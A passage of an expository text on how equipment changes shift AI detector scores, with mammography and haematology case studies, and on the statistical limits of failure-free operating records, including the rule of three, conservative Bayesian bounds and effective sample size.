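The best evidence that an equipment change can disrupt an AI system comes from breast screening. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram (breast X-ray), and the service recalls women with suspicious findings for more tests. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of different mammography systems on artificial intelligence performance*, tested a commercial AI called Mia on 55,916 screens from the service in Aberdeen, Scotland. The team ran the AI retrospectively on stored images from 2016 to 2019, so its output affected no patients.

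Mia gives each screen a score between 0 and 1. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.95, meaning a randomly chosen screen with cancer had a 95% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one without. But at the vendor's preset threshold of 0.1117, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled. Mia's training images included some from the same manufacturer's machines, but the vendor had not evaluated Mia on this model.

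The vendor then used local images to set a threshold of 0.2938. With this threshold, the monthly recall rate jumped at four of the five machines, on a different date at each. Metadata in the image files showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade of the machine's own software from version 1.7 to 1.8, while Mia remained unchanged.

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, monthly recall rate | 8.3% to 13.2% | 23.8% to 38.6% |
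| First human reader, monthly recall rate | 3.8% to 6.9% | 2.5% to 7.9% |
| First human reader, share of cancers found | 85.4% | 87.9% |

The different dates make other explanations unlikely, because a change in the women attending or in the season should have made the scores jump on all the machines at once. The human reader's results show that the images remained good enough for a person to read. De Vries and colleagues say the upgrade included several enhancements that may affect how the images look, but they do not identify which one changed the scores.

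The vendor finally set separate thresholds of 0.2712 for images from before the upgrade and 0.4319 for those from after it. The team tested them on 45,444 screens that the vendor had not used to set them. The recall rate fell from 48.3% with the preset threshold to 13.0%. This was still above the 9% that the UK programme accepts, so human readers would have had to check Mia's decisions. Mia found 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had detected, 21 fewer than with the preset threshold. The first human reader found 261.

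Mia's scores rose after the upgrade, which caused extra recalls that any clinic would notice within a month. A fall would have led to missed cancers, which are much harder to notice. Screening detected cancer in about eight in 1,000 women in the study, so at that rate a machine used to screen 300 women a month would detect only two or three cancers, and one fewer would look like chance.

### Scores that are too low

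Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found a machine with this problem in a Swiss study, *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*. They ran another commercial AI on 22,673 stored mammograms from three types of machine. They first chose one threshold for all three types, 23 on a scale from 0 to 100, because it gave the best balance between cancers found and false alarms. Then they chose a separate threshold for each type. The table includes only cancers that screening had detected.

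| Machine | Flagged at 23 | Cancers flagged at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Cancers flagged at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 60 of 62 | 37 | 12.9% | 58 of 62 |
| GE | 22.7% | 18 of 20 | 30 | 17.2% | 18 of 20 |
| Philips | 5.0% | 21 of 33 | 16 | 8.4% | 25 of 33 |

Under the common threshold, the AI missed 12 of the 33 cancers on the Philips machine. It produced so few alarms there that, judged by workload, the machine would have looked like the best of the three. The women screened on it were not very different from the others, and after adjusting for age, breast density and other factors, Blum and colleagues still found scores about 10 points lower on the Philips machine than on the other two. An executive of the AI company told them the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the gap.

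With separate thresholds, the AI flagged 12.7% of all mammograms instead of 18.6% and caught two more cancers overall. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the team chose and tested the thresholds on the same images. On the Philips machine, the AI still missed eight of 33 cancers, though the miss rate is uncertain with so few cases. Blum and colleagues suggest that clinics may have to stop using AI on some machines.

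### When a new threshold is enough

A new threshold works if the equipment changes the scores but keeps the images in the same order. Suppose it turns every score $s$ into $g(s)$, where $g$ always increases with $s$. A site that used the threshold $t$ can switch to $g(t)$ and get exactly the same decisions:

$$g(s)\ge g(t)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad s\ge t$$

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change either. A high AUC therefore does not show whether a threshold has become wrong. If the new equipment erases details that the detector uses, some images with the object will score lower than some images without it, and no threshold can restore the old performance.

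Google's mammography AI came close to the first case. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran it alongside normal screening at two London services in 2023, without letting it influence decisions. They had set its threshold on data from 2016. After about two weeks, the AI was flagging 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two services, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The AUC was 0.98 in both the earlier data and the live test, so the AI still ranked the images well.

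Equipment may explain only part of that shift, because seven years had passed and the human readers' results had also changed. But in the older data, Kelly and colleagues found a recall rate of 10.9% on the Hologic model that Aberdeen used and 6.3% on its predecessor. Recall figures from other programmes are therefore a poor guide to a new site. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compared six programmes, in which the effect of AI on recall ranged from a 21% fall to a 13% rise. It attributes the direction of the change to the choice of threshold and the handling of disagreements between readers, not to the algorithm.

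In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested 15 pretrained backbones on images of white blood cells from four public collections, each with its own microscope and laboratory procedures. They kept each backbone's weights fixed, trained a small classifier on its features from one collection, and tested it on the other three. Every backbone reached a macro-F1 of at least 0.98 on new images from the training collection, but scores on the other collections ranged from 0.25 to 0.70.

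DinoBloom-L, the best backbone on the collection used to train the classifier, came tenth on the collection that differed most from it, scoring 0.55 compared with 0.70 for the winner. DinoBloom had been pretrained on all three of the other collections, but this did not prevent the drop, and the small classifier had still learned from only one microscope.

Sharma and Tapadiva also found that the features strongly reflected the equipment. A simple classifier using these features identified a cell's collection 99.7% of the time, but its type only 89.1% of the time. Removing the parts of the features that differed most between collections raised the average macro-F1 by 0.06, so these differences explain some of the loss. DinoBloom was stable under simulated changes in stain colour but still failed on real images from another microscope. The collections also differ in their laboratories and patients,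 so the microscope may not account for the whole loss.

The models' confidence scores became misleading at the same time. The average gap between confidence and actual accuracy rose from 0.4 to 35 percentage points, mostly because the models were too confident. A correction fitted on the first collection barely helped, leaving a gap of 32 points. A correction fitted with labels from the new collection reduced the gap to 7 points. A site with new equipment therefore needs labelled images from that equipment.

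The features can instead be adjusted automatically to match unlabelled local images, which avoids the labelling. Sharma and Tapadiva found that a standard way of doing this helped when all cell types were about equally common, but lowered macro-F1 by 0.07 to 0.08 when one type dominated, as in real blood. A version that gave each predicted cell type equal weight did better, with an average gain of 0.06, but recovered only part of the loss. Most warehouse frames show an empty aisle, so the standard method could make performance worse there for the same reason.

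### Collecting images for a new threshold

There are often too few images of the rare class to set a new threshold. In Aberdeen, so few women with cancer had attended since the upgrade that the team had to give the vendor 35 more cancer cases for the second threshold. Sandireddy's method uses the score in position α(n+1), where α is the target miss rate and n is the number of images that contain the object. This position must be at least 1, so a 5% target requires at least 19 such images and a 1% target requires at least 99. A mammography machine that records two or three cancers a month would take about eight months to record 19.

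Kelly and colleagues did not have to wait, because they relied mainly on the recall rate, which can be calculated without confirmed cancers. This method controls the number of alarms but does not measure missed cancers. On the Swiss Philips machine, a manager using it with a target recall rate of 5% would have left the threshold at 23, where the AI missed more than a third of the cancers.

The new recorder can capture hundreds of people walking in a single shift, so the warehouse could soon set a threshold that suits them. If that threshold were 0.4, runners would probably still fall below it, since they scored about 0.2 with the old recorder. The site has no footage of runners from the new recorder.

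## What a record without failures proves

With no footage of runners, the warehouse's main evidence about its detector is the record of its first six months. A manager who concludes from it that the detector is safe there is relying on an argument with several steps:

1. Nobody recorded a failure in six months.
2. A serious weakness would have lowered the detector's average accuracy.
3. The six months included the conditions that matter.
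4. Staff would have noticed any dangerous miss.
5. Six months is long enough to rule out all but very rare failures.
6. The coming months will resemble the past six.

The first of these is a fact about the record, but the rest are assumptions, and any of them can be wrong even when no failures have been logged.

### A weakness hidden in an average

In the earlier arithmetic, runners raised the overall miss rate only from 2.00% to 2.09%. To detect so small a rise, reviewers would need a very large sample. For the difference to reach twice its standard error, they would have to label about 100,000 randomly chosen frames:

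$$n\approx\left(\frac{2\sqrt{0.02\times0.98}}{0.00088}\right)^2\approx101{,}000$$

Even then, they would learn only that the rate was slightly higher than expected, not that runners were the cause. Ten frames of runners from ten different crossings would be far more informative. A detector that misses 90% of runners would miss about nine of the ten, while one that misses 2% would most likely miss none.

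### Conditions outside the evaluation window

Some conditions are so rare that they may not occur in the evaluation window at all. If an event happens at random, on average once every six months, the probability that a window of $t$ months contains none is

$$P(\text{none})=e^{-t/6}$$

| Length of window | Chance that the condition never occurs |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 61% |
| 6 months | 37% |
| 12 months | 14% |
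| 18 months | 5% |

The condition occurs every six months on average, so it takes 18 months to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. One occurrence is also a weak test, because a detector that misses half of all runners has a 50% chance of passing it.

A site usually has more than one rare condition. Suppose there are ten, such as a power cut, a burst pipe or a visitor in fancy dress, and each occurs independently once every six months on average. In a six-month window, between three and four of them will not occur on average, and the chance that all ten occur is about 1%.

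Seasonal conditions are worse because they don't occur at random through the year. Suppose low winter sun shines through a loading door and dazzles the camera twice a year on average, always between December and February. If these events were spread randomly through the year, a six-month window would have a 37% chance of missing them. But a window from April to September will certainly miss them, even if it starts a month earlier. A three-month window from December to February would miss them only 14% of the time.

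The new recorder's encoding was not present at the warehouse until the contractor installed the recorder, so no earlier window, however long, could have included it.

### Misses that leave no trace

A miss looks like an empty aisle in the detector's output, so it enters the record only if it has consequences or someone compares the output with the video.

Suppose, unlike in the original example, that someone runs across the aisle once a week and the detector misses nine of every ten runners. Suppose also that a forklift is close enough to be dangerous in 5% of crossings. Over 26 weeks, the detector will miss about 23 runners, but only about one of them will be near a forklift. There is a 30% chance that none will be. Even when a forklift is near, the driver may see the runner and brake, in which case nobody will report a detector failure.

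Statistical methods for software generally assume that every failure is detected. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists perfect failure detection among the conditions for using the standard formulas, so an assessor must count every real failure, including any that another fault masks.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe how to meet that condition for a monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes. The car logs the monitor's inputs and decisions. If the monitor allowed the move, analysts can often use the later data to judge whether it should have intervened. If it intervened, they have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, because a safe stop does not prove that stopping was necessary.

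Misses at the warehouse are the easier kind, because the stored video shows whether someone was in the aisle. But a reviewer has to watch video from times when the detector reported nothing, since checking only the alarms will find false alarms and no misses. The log also needs to record which kind of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad found that logs without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to allow for the omission.

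A human backup can hide misses too. *Proven In Use* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes a company that runs an automated vehicle with a safety driver until it has enough experience to remove the driver. If the warehouse posted a marshal at the crossing for the first six months, the marshal would stop forklifts for runners the detector missed. An empty incident log from that period would reflect the combined performance of the detector and the marshal.

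### The rule of three

Suppose that staff noticed every failure and that conditions do not change. Even then, the record can only rule out failure rates above a certain level. If a detector fails on a given day with probability $p$, independently of other days, it gets through $n$ days without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time satisfies

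$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, presented the rule of three to doctors. By this rule, after 180 days without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the daily failure rate is 3/180, or 1 in 60. The record is therefore compatible with about six bad days a year, though the true rate could be far lower.

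*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limits on the risk ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations, depending on the size of the series. Eypasch called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend a technique based on one such series.

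Safety engineers often need much lower limits on the failure rate. By Ladkin and Littlewood's figures, claiming less than one failure per 100,000 hours requires 300,000 failure-free hours for 95% confidence and 460,000 for 99%. A single camera running continuously would take 34 years to reach 300,000 hours.

Counting frames instead of days makes the record look much stronger. At 30 frames per second, 180 days contain about 467 million frames, which would put the limit at one failure in 156 million frames. That would be valid only if each frame were a separate trial, and neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. (Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive limits that allow for doubt about independence.)

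The rule also applies to each condition separately, with $n$ as the number of times that condition occurred. The table gives exact limits because the approximation $3/n$ is poor when $n$ is small.

| Runners who crossed, all detected | 95% upper limit on the share of runners missed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A site can have thousands of clean crossings by walkers and still be in the top row for runners.

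### The goal-line failure at Aston Villa

Hawk-Eye's goal-line system for professional football had a long record before it failed in June 2020. Aston Villa's goalkeeper fumbled a Sheffield United free kick and appeared to carry the ball over the line, but the system sent no signal to the referee, who did not award a goal. According to the Premier League's *MW30 VAR review*, Hawk-Eye said the goalkeeper, a defender and the goalpost had hidden the ball from all seven cameras around that goal. The company said it had not seen this level of occlusion before in over 9,000 matches. The system had passed its test before kick-off and remained functional throughout.

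Hawk-Eye's statement is only about this degree of occlusion and does not rule out earlier failures of other kinds. Silicon Republic, writing before football adopted the system, described it as software that picks out a group of pixels as the ball and calculates its position from several camera views, not as a pretrained network. The case is therefore not evidence about how learned features transfer, but the same statistics apply to its record as to a pretrained model's.

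By the rule of three, 9,000 matches without such an occlusion put the upper limit on the failure rate at 1 in 3,000 matches. A system used in thousands of matches a year could therefore still fail about once a year. A second failure came in September 2022, when Huddersfield's Yuta Nakayama put the ball over Blackpool's line and the players, goalkeeper and post again blocked the cameras' view. Sky Sports' *Huddersfield and English Football League receive apology from Hawk-Eye* put the total by then at more than 15,000 matches. Two reported failures in about 15,000 matches is a rate of roughly 1 in 7,500, well below the upper limit.

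The number of matches also overstates how much the system was tested in this condition, because in most matches nobody carries the ball over the line in a crowd. If this condition arose in one match in 100 (an invented figure), the 9,000 matches would contain 90 relevant trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate in those trials would be about 3%. Michaelides's article *The Millimetre Margin*, on Hawk-Eye's website, now gives a total of more than 35,000 matches, which overstates the testing in the same way.

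Before the system was introduced, the Premier League's *How Hawk-Eye's goal-line technology will work* (2013) addressed the possibility of players blocking the view. It said that in extensive tests the ball had always been visible enough for a decision. Those tests were also a record without failures, but they evidently did not include an arrangement of players like the one at Villa Park.

The missing signal also affected the people who could have corrected the error. The system signals a goal only when at least two cameras can see the ball, so the referee's watch gives no signal if the ball has not crossed the line or if too few cameras can see it. The video assistant referee was allowed to check for a goal in 2020 but chose not to intervene, partly because the officials had received no signal. In 2022, players blocked the officials' view as well as the cameras', according to the BBC's *Huddersfield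 Town 'goal' v Blackpool denied due to goal-line technology failure*.

### "Proven in use"

Finally, the manager assumes that the future will resemble the past. The ISO rule on "proven in use" arguments requires nearly identical conditions. Yet Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, say that engineers need such arguments when they want to use an existing product in a different environment from the one it was developed for. Engineers therefore want these arguments most when a change of environment makes the rule's main requirement hardest to meet.

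Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have the same distribution as those in the record, and that "similar" is not enough. They give the example of software that stops performing its safety function while in maintenance mode, which a technician enters with a special combination of inputs. The supplier leaves maintenance sessions out of the operating history because they seem irrelevant. If a new customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail there, even though every other input matches the history.

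*Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”* (Ladkin, 2013) uses an invented example to show how a reasonable engineer might make this mistake. A company's 100 temperature sensors have logged more than half a million hours in service without a dangerous failure. They normally work at about 100°C. When a plant overheats, the temperature may reach 500°C for some hours, after which staff shut the plant down and the sensor's software restarts. A new customer's plant runs that hot for a few hours every day without shutting down. This is within the sensor's specification, so the assessor accepts the record.

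The sensors for the new plant also contain a newer chip, which reports more errors in extreme conditions. The software can handle four errors at once only twice between restarts. The third time, its memory overflows and it crashes. At the old plants, it had always been restarted before that happened. At the new one, the sensor fails about once every two weeks, but the safety target allows only one failure in about ten years. By the rule of three, half a million hours without a failure at the old plants put the upper limit on the failure rate at about one in 167,000 hours. The actual rate at the new plant is about 500 times that limit.

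In the story, both the chip and the environment change, so neither alone explains the failure. The part that crashed also logged the errors, so the record might not have included such a crash.

Koopman, Kane and Black cite the loss of the rocket Ariane 5 on flight 501. Its engineers had reused a navigation system from Ariane 4, arguing that it was proven in use. They had also left in software that only the older rocket needed, to avoid qualifying the system again, and this contributed to the accident. Koopman, Kane and Black warn that designers may not know about some of the assumptions built into a product about its environment, so a careful comparison of old and new conditions can still miss a difference.

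### What a clean record does rule out

A long record without failures is still useful evidence. If the warehouse detector failed visibly on one day in seven, its chance of getting through 180 days without a visible failure would be less than one in a trillion. At one day in 30, the chance would be only 0.2%. Six clean months are good evidence that the detector works for people who walk through the aisle every day, provided that someone has checked for misses.

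The rule of three can also set the upper limit too high, because it leaves out everything known before the record began. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, make this objection with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A dye that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new dye to 167 patients and see no reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit at 1.8%, 12 times the old dye's risk, although nobody had reason to think the new dye was that dangerous.

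Winkler and colleagues instead start with a prior, a probability distribution for the risk based on what the doctors believed before the trial. Its average is 0.15%, the same as the old dye's risk, and it gives a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the average drops to 0.022% and the 95% limit to 0.11%. So a small record without failures can substantially change a well-founded estimate.

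They also show that a cautious figure in one calculation can be incautious in the next. A newborn screening test gave its first positive result after about 13,000 correct negatives. The baby's chance of having the rare disorder came to 1.8% when the rule-of-three limit was used as the false-alarm rate, and 5.3% when the rate was based on a considered prior. Similarly, a guard who assumes the highest false-alarm rate that the record allows will be too quick to dismiss the first real alarm.

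Choosing the prior is difficult. An old dye served as a guide for the new one. For a detector at a new site, the natural guide is its performance elsewhere, but camera-trap studies found that this varies widely from site to site. A supposedly neutral prior does not solve the problem either. For ten trials without a failure, Winkler and colleagues found that commonly used neutral priors and close variants gave upper limits from almost zero to 23.8%.

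### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference uses prior knowledge without requiring a full prior distribution. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask the assessor only for a limited belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. Many priors fit that belief. The method finds the one under which the record supports the least confidence, and reports that confidence.

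Let $p$ be the failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out, $\varepsilon$ a lower rate that the developers aimed for, and $\theta$ the assessor's prior confidence that they achieved it. For a record without failures, the worst case has only two possibilities. Either the system fails at a rate of exactly $\varepsilon$, the highest rate that still meets the target, or it fails at a rate just above $p$, which gives an unacceptable system its best chance of a clean record. Leaving aside a tiny minimum rate that Zhao and colleagues also include, Bayes' theorem then gives

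$$\Pr(\text{rate}\le p\mid n\text{ clean trials})\ \ge\ \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

The next table applies this to the warehouse's 180 days, with a target ten times stricter than the claim in each case.

| Claim about the detector | Prior confidence in the target | Confidence in the claim after 180 clean days |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on at most 1 day in 60 | 80% | 98% |
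| Fails on at most 1 day in 60 | 20% | 79% |
| Fails on at most 1 day in 365 | 80% | 86% |
| Fails on at most 1 day in 365 | 20% | 28% |

After six months without a failure, a manager who already had good reason to trust the detector can accept the weaker claim. The same record adds little support for the claim that the detector has at most one bad day a year. All four figures apply only to days drawn from the same mix of conditions as the record.

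Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. Under the rule of three, a car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million. One who is 10% confident needs 476 million, because the method gives weak prior knowledge no more weight than is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong confidence might come from a simple safety system that engineers can verify separately, but a warehouse with only a neural detector and a signal has no such system.

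### Moving a record to a changed environment

The same method can combine a record without failures from one place with a shorter one from another. The assessor must then also supply $\varphi$, their confidence that the new place is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more miles a car that has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death must drive in City B to support the same claim about human drivers.

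| Confidence that City B is no worse | Further miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

With 80% confidence, City B needs more than twice as many miles as City A did. This is partly because the calculation gives City B no prior of its own, only the comparison with City A. It is also because the clean record could mean either that the car is good everywhere or that City A is easy and City B is hard. More clean miles in City A cannot distinguish between these explanations, and beyond a certain point they make the second relatively more likely. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case.

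*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a more favourable example. A self-driving car has driven in a city for a winter and is about to drive there, unchanged, in summer. The assessor wants to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000 scenarios, where a scenario is a short sequence of traffic events. This time the assessor has a prior for both seasons, and is 80% confident for each that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that the rate is no higher in summer than in winter, because adverse scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 9% of the total in summer and 14% in winter.

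On these assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios can replace about 120 clean summer ones. The benefit levels off as the winter record grows, because more winter driving cannot remove the 10% doubt about summer. The figure of 120 is rough. By the paper's numbers, 200 summer scenarios alone raise confidence from 80% to 84.4%, and adding 1,000 winter ones raises it to about 89.9%, which is more than 120 extra summer scenarios would be expected to add. Even so, a winter scenario is worth much less than a summer one, in a case chosen to favour the winter record.

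The example depends on the new season having fewer adverse scenarios. If the car moved from summer to winter, their share would rise from 9% to 14%, and the same reasoning would suggest that the new environment is worse. A detector faces the same problem when it moves from a site where runners make 1% of crossings to one where they make 20%. The assessor then has no basis for the 90% confidence in "no worse" that the weather figures supported in the example. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the guaranteed confidence is zero if $\varphi$ is no greater than $1-\theta$, however long the old record is.

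An assessor can still use part of the record by counting the hard condition separately. Suppose the detector handled $n_c$ crossings of each kind $c$ at the old site without a miss, and that kind makes up a share $w_c$ of crossings at the new one. If each kind is equally hard at both sites, the worst case concentrates all the failures that the record allows in the kind with the largest ratio of $w_c$ to $n_c$:

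$$\text{upper limit at the new site}\approx3\times\max_c\frac{w_c}{n_c}$$

The limits below assume an old record of 10,000 crossings without a failure and a new site where 20% of people run. They are exact values where the approximation is poor.

| Runners among the 10,000 old crossings | 95% upper limit on misses at the new site | Clean crossings at the new site that would give the same limit |
|---|---|---|
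| 2,000 | 0.03% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 0.6% | About 500 |
| 10 | 5.2% | About 56 |
| 0 | 20% | About 13 |

Bishop and Povyakalo's *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* treats the same problem, in which a system meets a different mix of demands in operation than in testing. The table is optimistic if runners are harder to detect at the new site. It also requires a count of the runners at the old site, which a log that lists only failures does not contain.

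## Why a long test can still lack variety

The limits for a new site depend on how many separate crossings of each kind the camera recorded, not on how long it ran. Another month of the same few workers in the same light adds millions of frames but perhaps no new kind of scene. A test report that gives only hours or frames therefore describes the length of the evaluation window but not its variety.

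### How many independent frames a video contains

Suppose a site tests its detector on 100 clips from different days, each with 1,000 frames. Within a clip, the detector's hits and misses are correlated, like those in the runner's 48 frames. Let $n$ be the total number of frames, $m$ the number per clip, and $r$ the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same clip. If $r$ is 0, the frames are unrelated, and if it is 1, all the frames in a clip give the same outcome. With a variance of $\sigma^2$ for each outcome, the variance of the average is

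$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\,r\bigr]$$

because each frame is correlated with the $m-1$ others in its clip. Statisticians call the bracket the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}=\frac{100{,}000}{1+999\times0.5}\approx200$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 100,000 frames give about as much information as 200 independent ones. The table shows how the equivalent number of independent frames in 100 clips depends on how many frames reviewers label per clip.

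| Frames labelled per clip | $r=0.1$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 526 | 182 | 110 |
| 100 | 917 | 198 | 111 |
| 1,000 | 991 | 200 | 111 |

As clips get longer, the effective size approaches a limit, which is the number of clips divided by $r$. At a correlation of 0.5, labelling ten frames from each clip gives an effective size of 182 out of a possible 200, with a hundredth of the labelling work. Adding another 100 clips would double the effective size.

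The correlation of 0.5 is invented, but a site can measure the effect on its own results. Maheshwari (2026) did so in *Prediction or Persistence?*, using 27,000 trials from 704 videos of household work. In each trial, a model had to pick the true continuation of a short clip from eleven candidates. The best model was 73.6% accurate, with a margin of error of 0.53 percentage points if the trials were treated as independent. Maheshwari then drew 704 videos at random with replacement, kept all the trials from each, recalculated the accuracy and repeated this 10,000 times. The margin rose to 1.12 points, about what 6,000 independent trials would give. For a much weaker model it rose only from 0.41 to 0.45 points, equivalent to about 22,000 independent trials. A test's effective size depends on whether a model's errors cluster in particular videos, so a figure for one detector may not hold for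 another.

More recordings shrink the margin of error, but slowly. *Social Signal Bench* (2026) tests how well models recognise signals such as stress and hesitation. In a simulation for the benchmark, the margin of error on a score between 0 and 1 was 0.17 with 10 recordings, 0.09 with 40 and 0.04 with 196.

A warehouse camera produces one continuous stream instead of separate clips. If the correlation between frames fades exponentially, *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the effective sample size as roughly $n/(2\tau)$, where $n$ is the number of frames and $\tau$ is the number of frames over which the correlation falls to about 37%. If that drop takes an hour, the 467 million frames recorded over the warehouse's 180 days are equivalent to about 2,160 independent ones. A higher frame rate would not change the result, since it raises $n$ and $\tau$ by the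 same factor. But different features of a scene have different values of $\tau$. A person's pose changes within a second, daylight over hours and the season over months, so one recording can include many independent poses but only one or two seasons.

Clustering also makes a test without failures more likely. Suppose a detector misses the person in 1% of frames. If the misses occurred at random, 100,000 frames without a miss would be practically impossible. If they filled one whole clip in every 100 on average, a test of 100 clips would have a 37% chance of containing no misses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the same point about sets of similar test prompts. It also warns that the design effect describes the variance of an average, so using $n_{\text{eff}}$ to calculate the chance of zero failures is only an approximation. Treating each clip as a single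 trial is more cautious.

### A good average over a group that fails

Even independent clips can hide a failing group if nobody has labelled it. The earlier arithmetic counted runners and walkers separately, but boxes are usually labelled only "person", so nobody can calculate a miss rate for runners from those labels. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A class contains subsets that nobody has identified, and a model can do badly on one of them while its average performance stays high.

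Their main example is a network that detects pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall, on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87, which matched the published result for that kind of model. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had a drain.

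| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Share of positive results that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

The network had probably learned to use the drain as a shortcut, much as a camera-trap model can use a fallen log. Patients with a drain are already being treated, whereas an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. More test images from the same hospitals would have confirmed the 0.87 without revealing this weakness.

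A group can also fail because it is rare or hard to see. A network for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of them overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones, which made up 38 of the 643 fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had listed the subtypes in advance and labelled the test images accordingly, a method that works only for subtypes somebody thinks of. Looking through errors, as with the drains, can reveal unexpected groups, but the reviewer has to spot a pattern, which is difficult when a group appears only a few times.

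They also tried grouping images automatically by the network's internal features. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 17% of cases in a group with many errors and 84% in a group with few, a strong hint for a human reviewer. On X-rays of limbs, the same method separated almost nothing. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that such grouping can fail because training tends to make networks ignore irrelevant variation, so their features may not contain the property that distinguishes the failing images. It adds that splitting results by recorded attributes misses failures caused by image-signal properties that clinical logs don't record. A warehouse log has the same gap if it records the date and camera but not the blur length or compression level.

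Hidden groups are still a problem in current research. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, used Waterbirds, a dataset where most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. With ordinary training, the model was 57.3% accurate on the worst combination of bird and background. Kumar altered the training images slightly, noted which predictions flipped, and used those images to rebalance the training data. This raised accuracy on the worst combination to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. The method needs no group labels, but it can only find exceptions that are in the training data.

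Knowing the group does not help much if the test contains only a couple of examples from it. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026), the smallest groups in most datasets had two images each. The scores used to choose between corrected models were consistently too high, and for some datasets these scores also favoured the wrong settings. A model that is right half the time on such a group has a 25% chance of getting both images right. A developer who tries 20 settings, each with that chance, will almost certainly find one that gets both right.

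### Models that an ordinary test cannot separate

A training process can also produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call such a process underspecified. The ordinary test gives a supplier no reason to choose one of these models over another, so which one the supplier ships is largely a matter of chance.

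To show this, they trained 50 copies of the same image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model from a single checkpoint, changing only the seed and how they set the starting values of the new weights. They tested all 80 on artificially degraded photographs at the highest severity. The table gives the average accuracy, followed by the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

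| Test photographs | 50 trained from scratch | 30 fine-tuned from one checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9%, 0.1 | 86.2%, 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7%, 0.3 | 72.3%, 0.2 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1%, 0.8 | 46.2%, 1.9 |
| Pixelation | 19.7%, 2.4 | 55.5%, 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0%, 0.7 | 51.5%, 0.8 |

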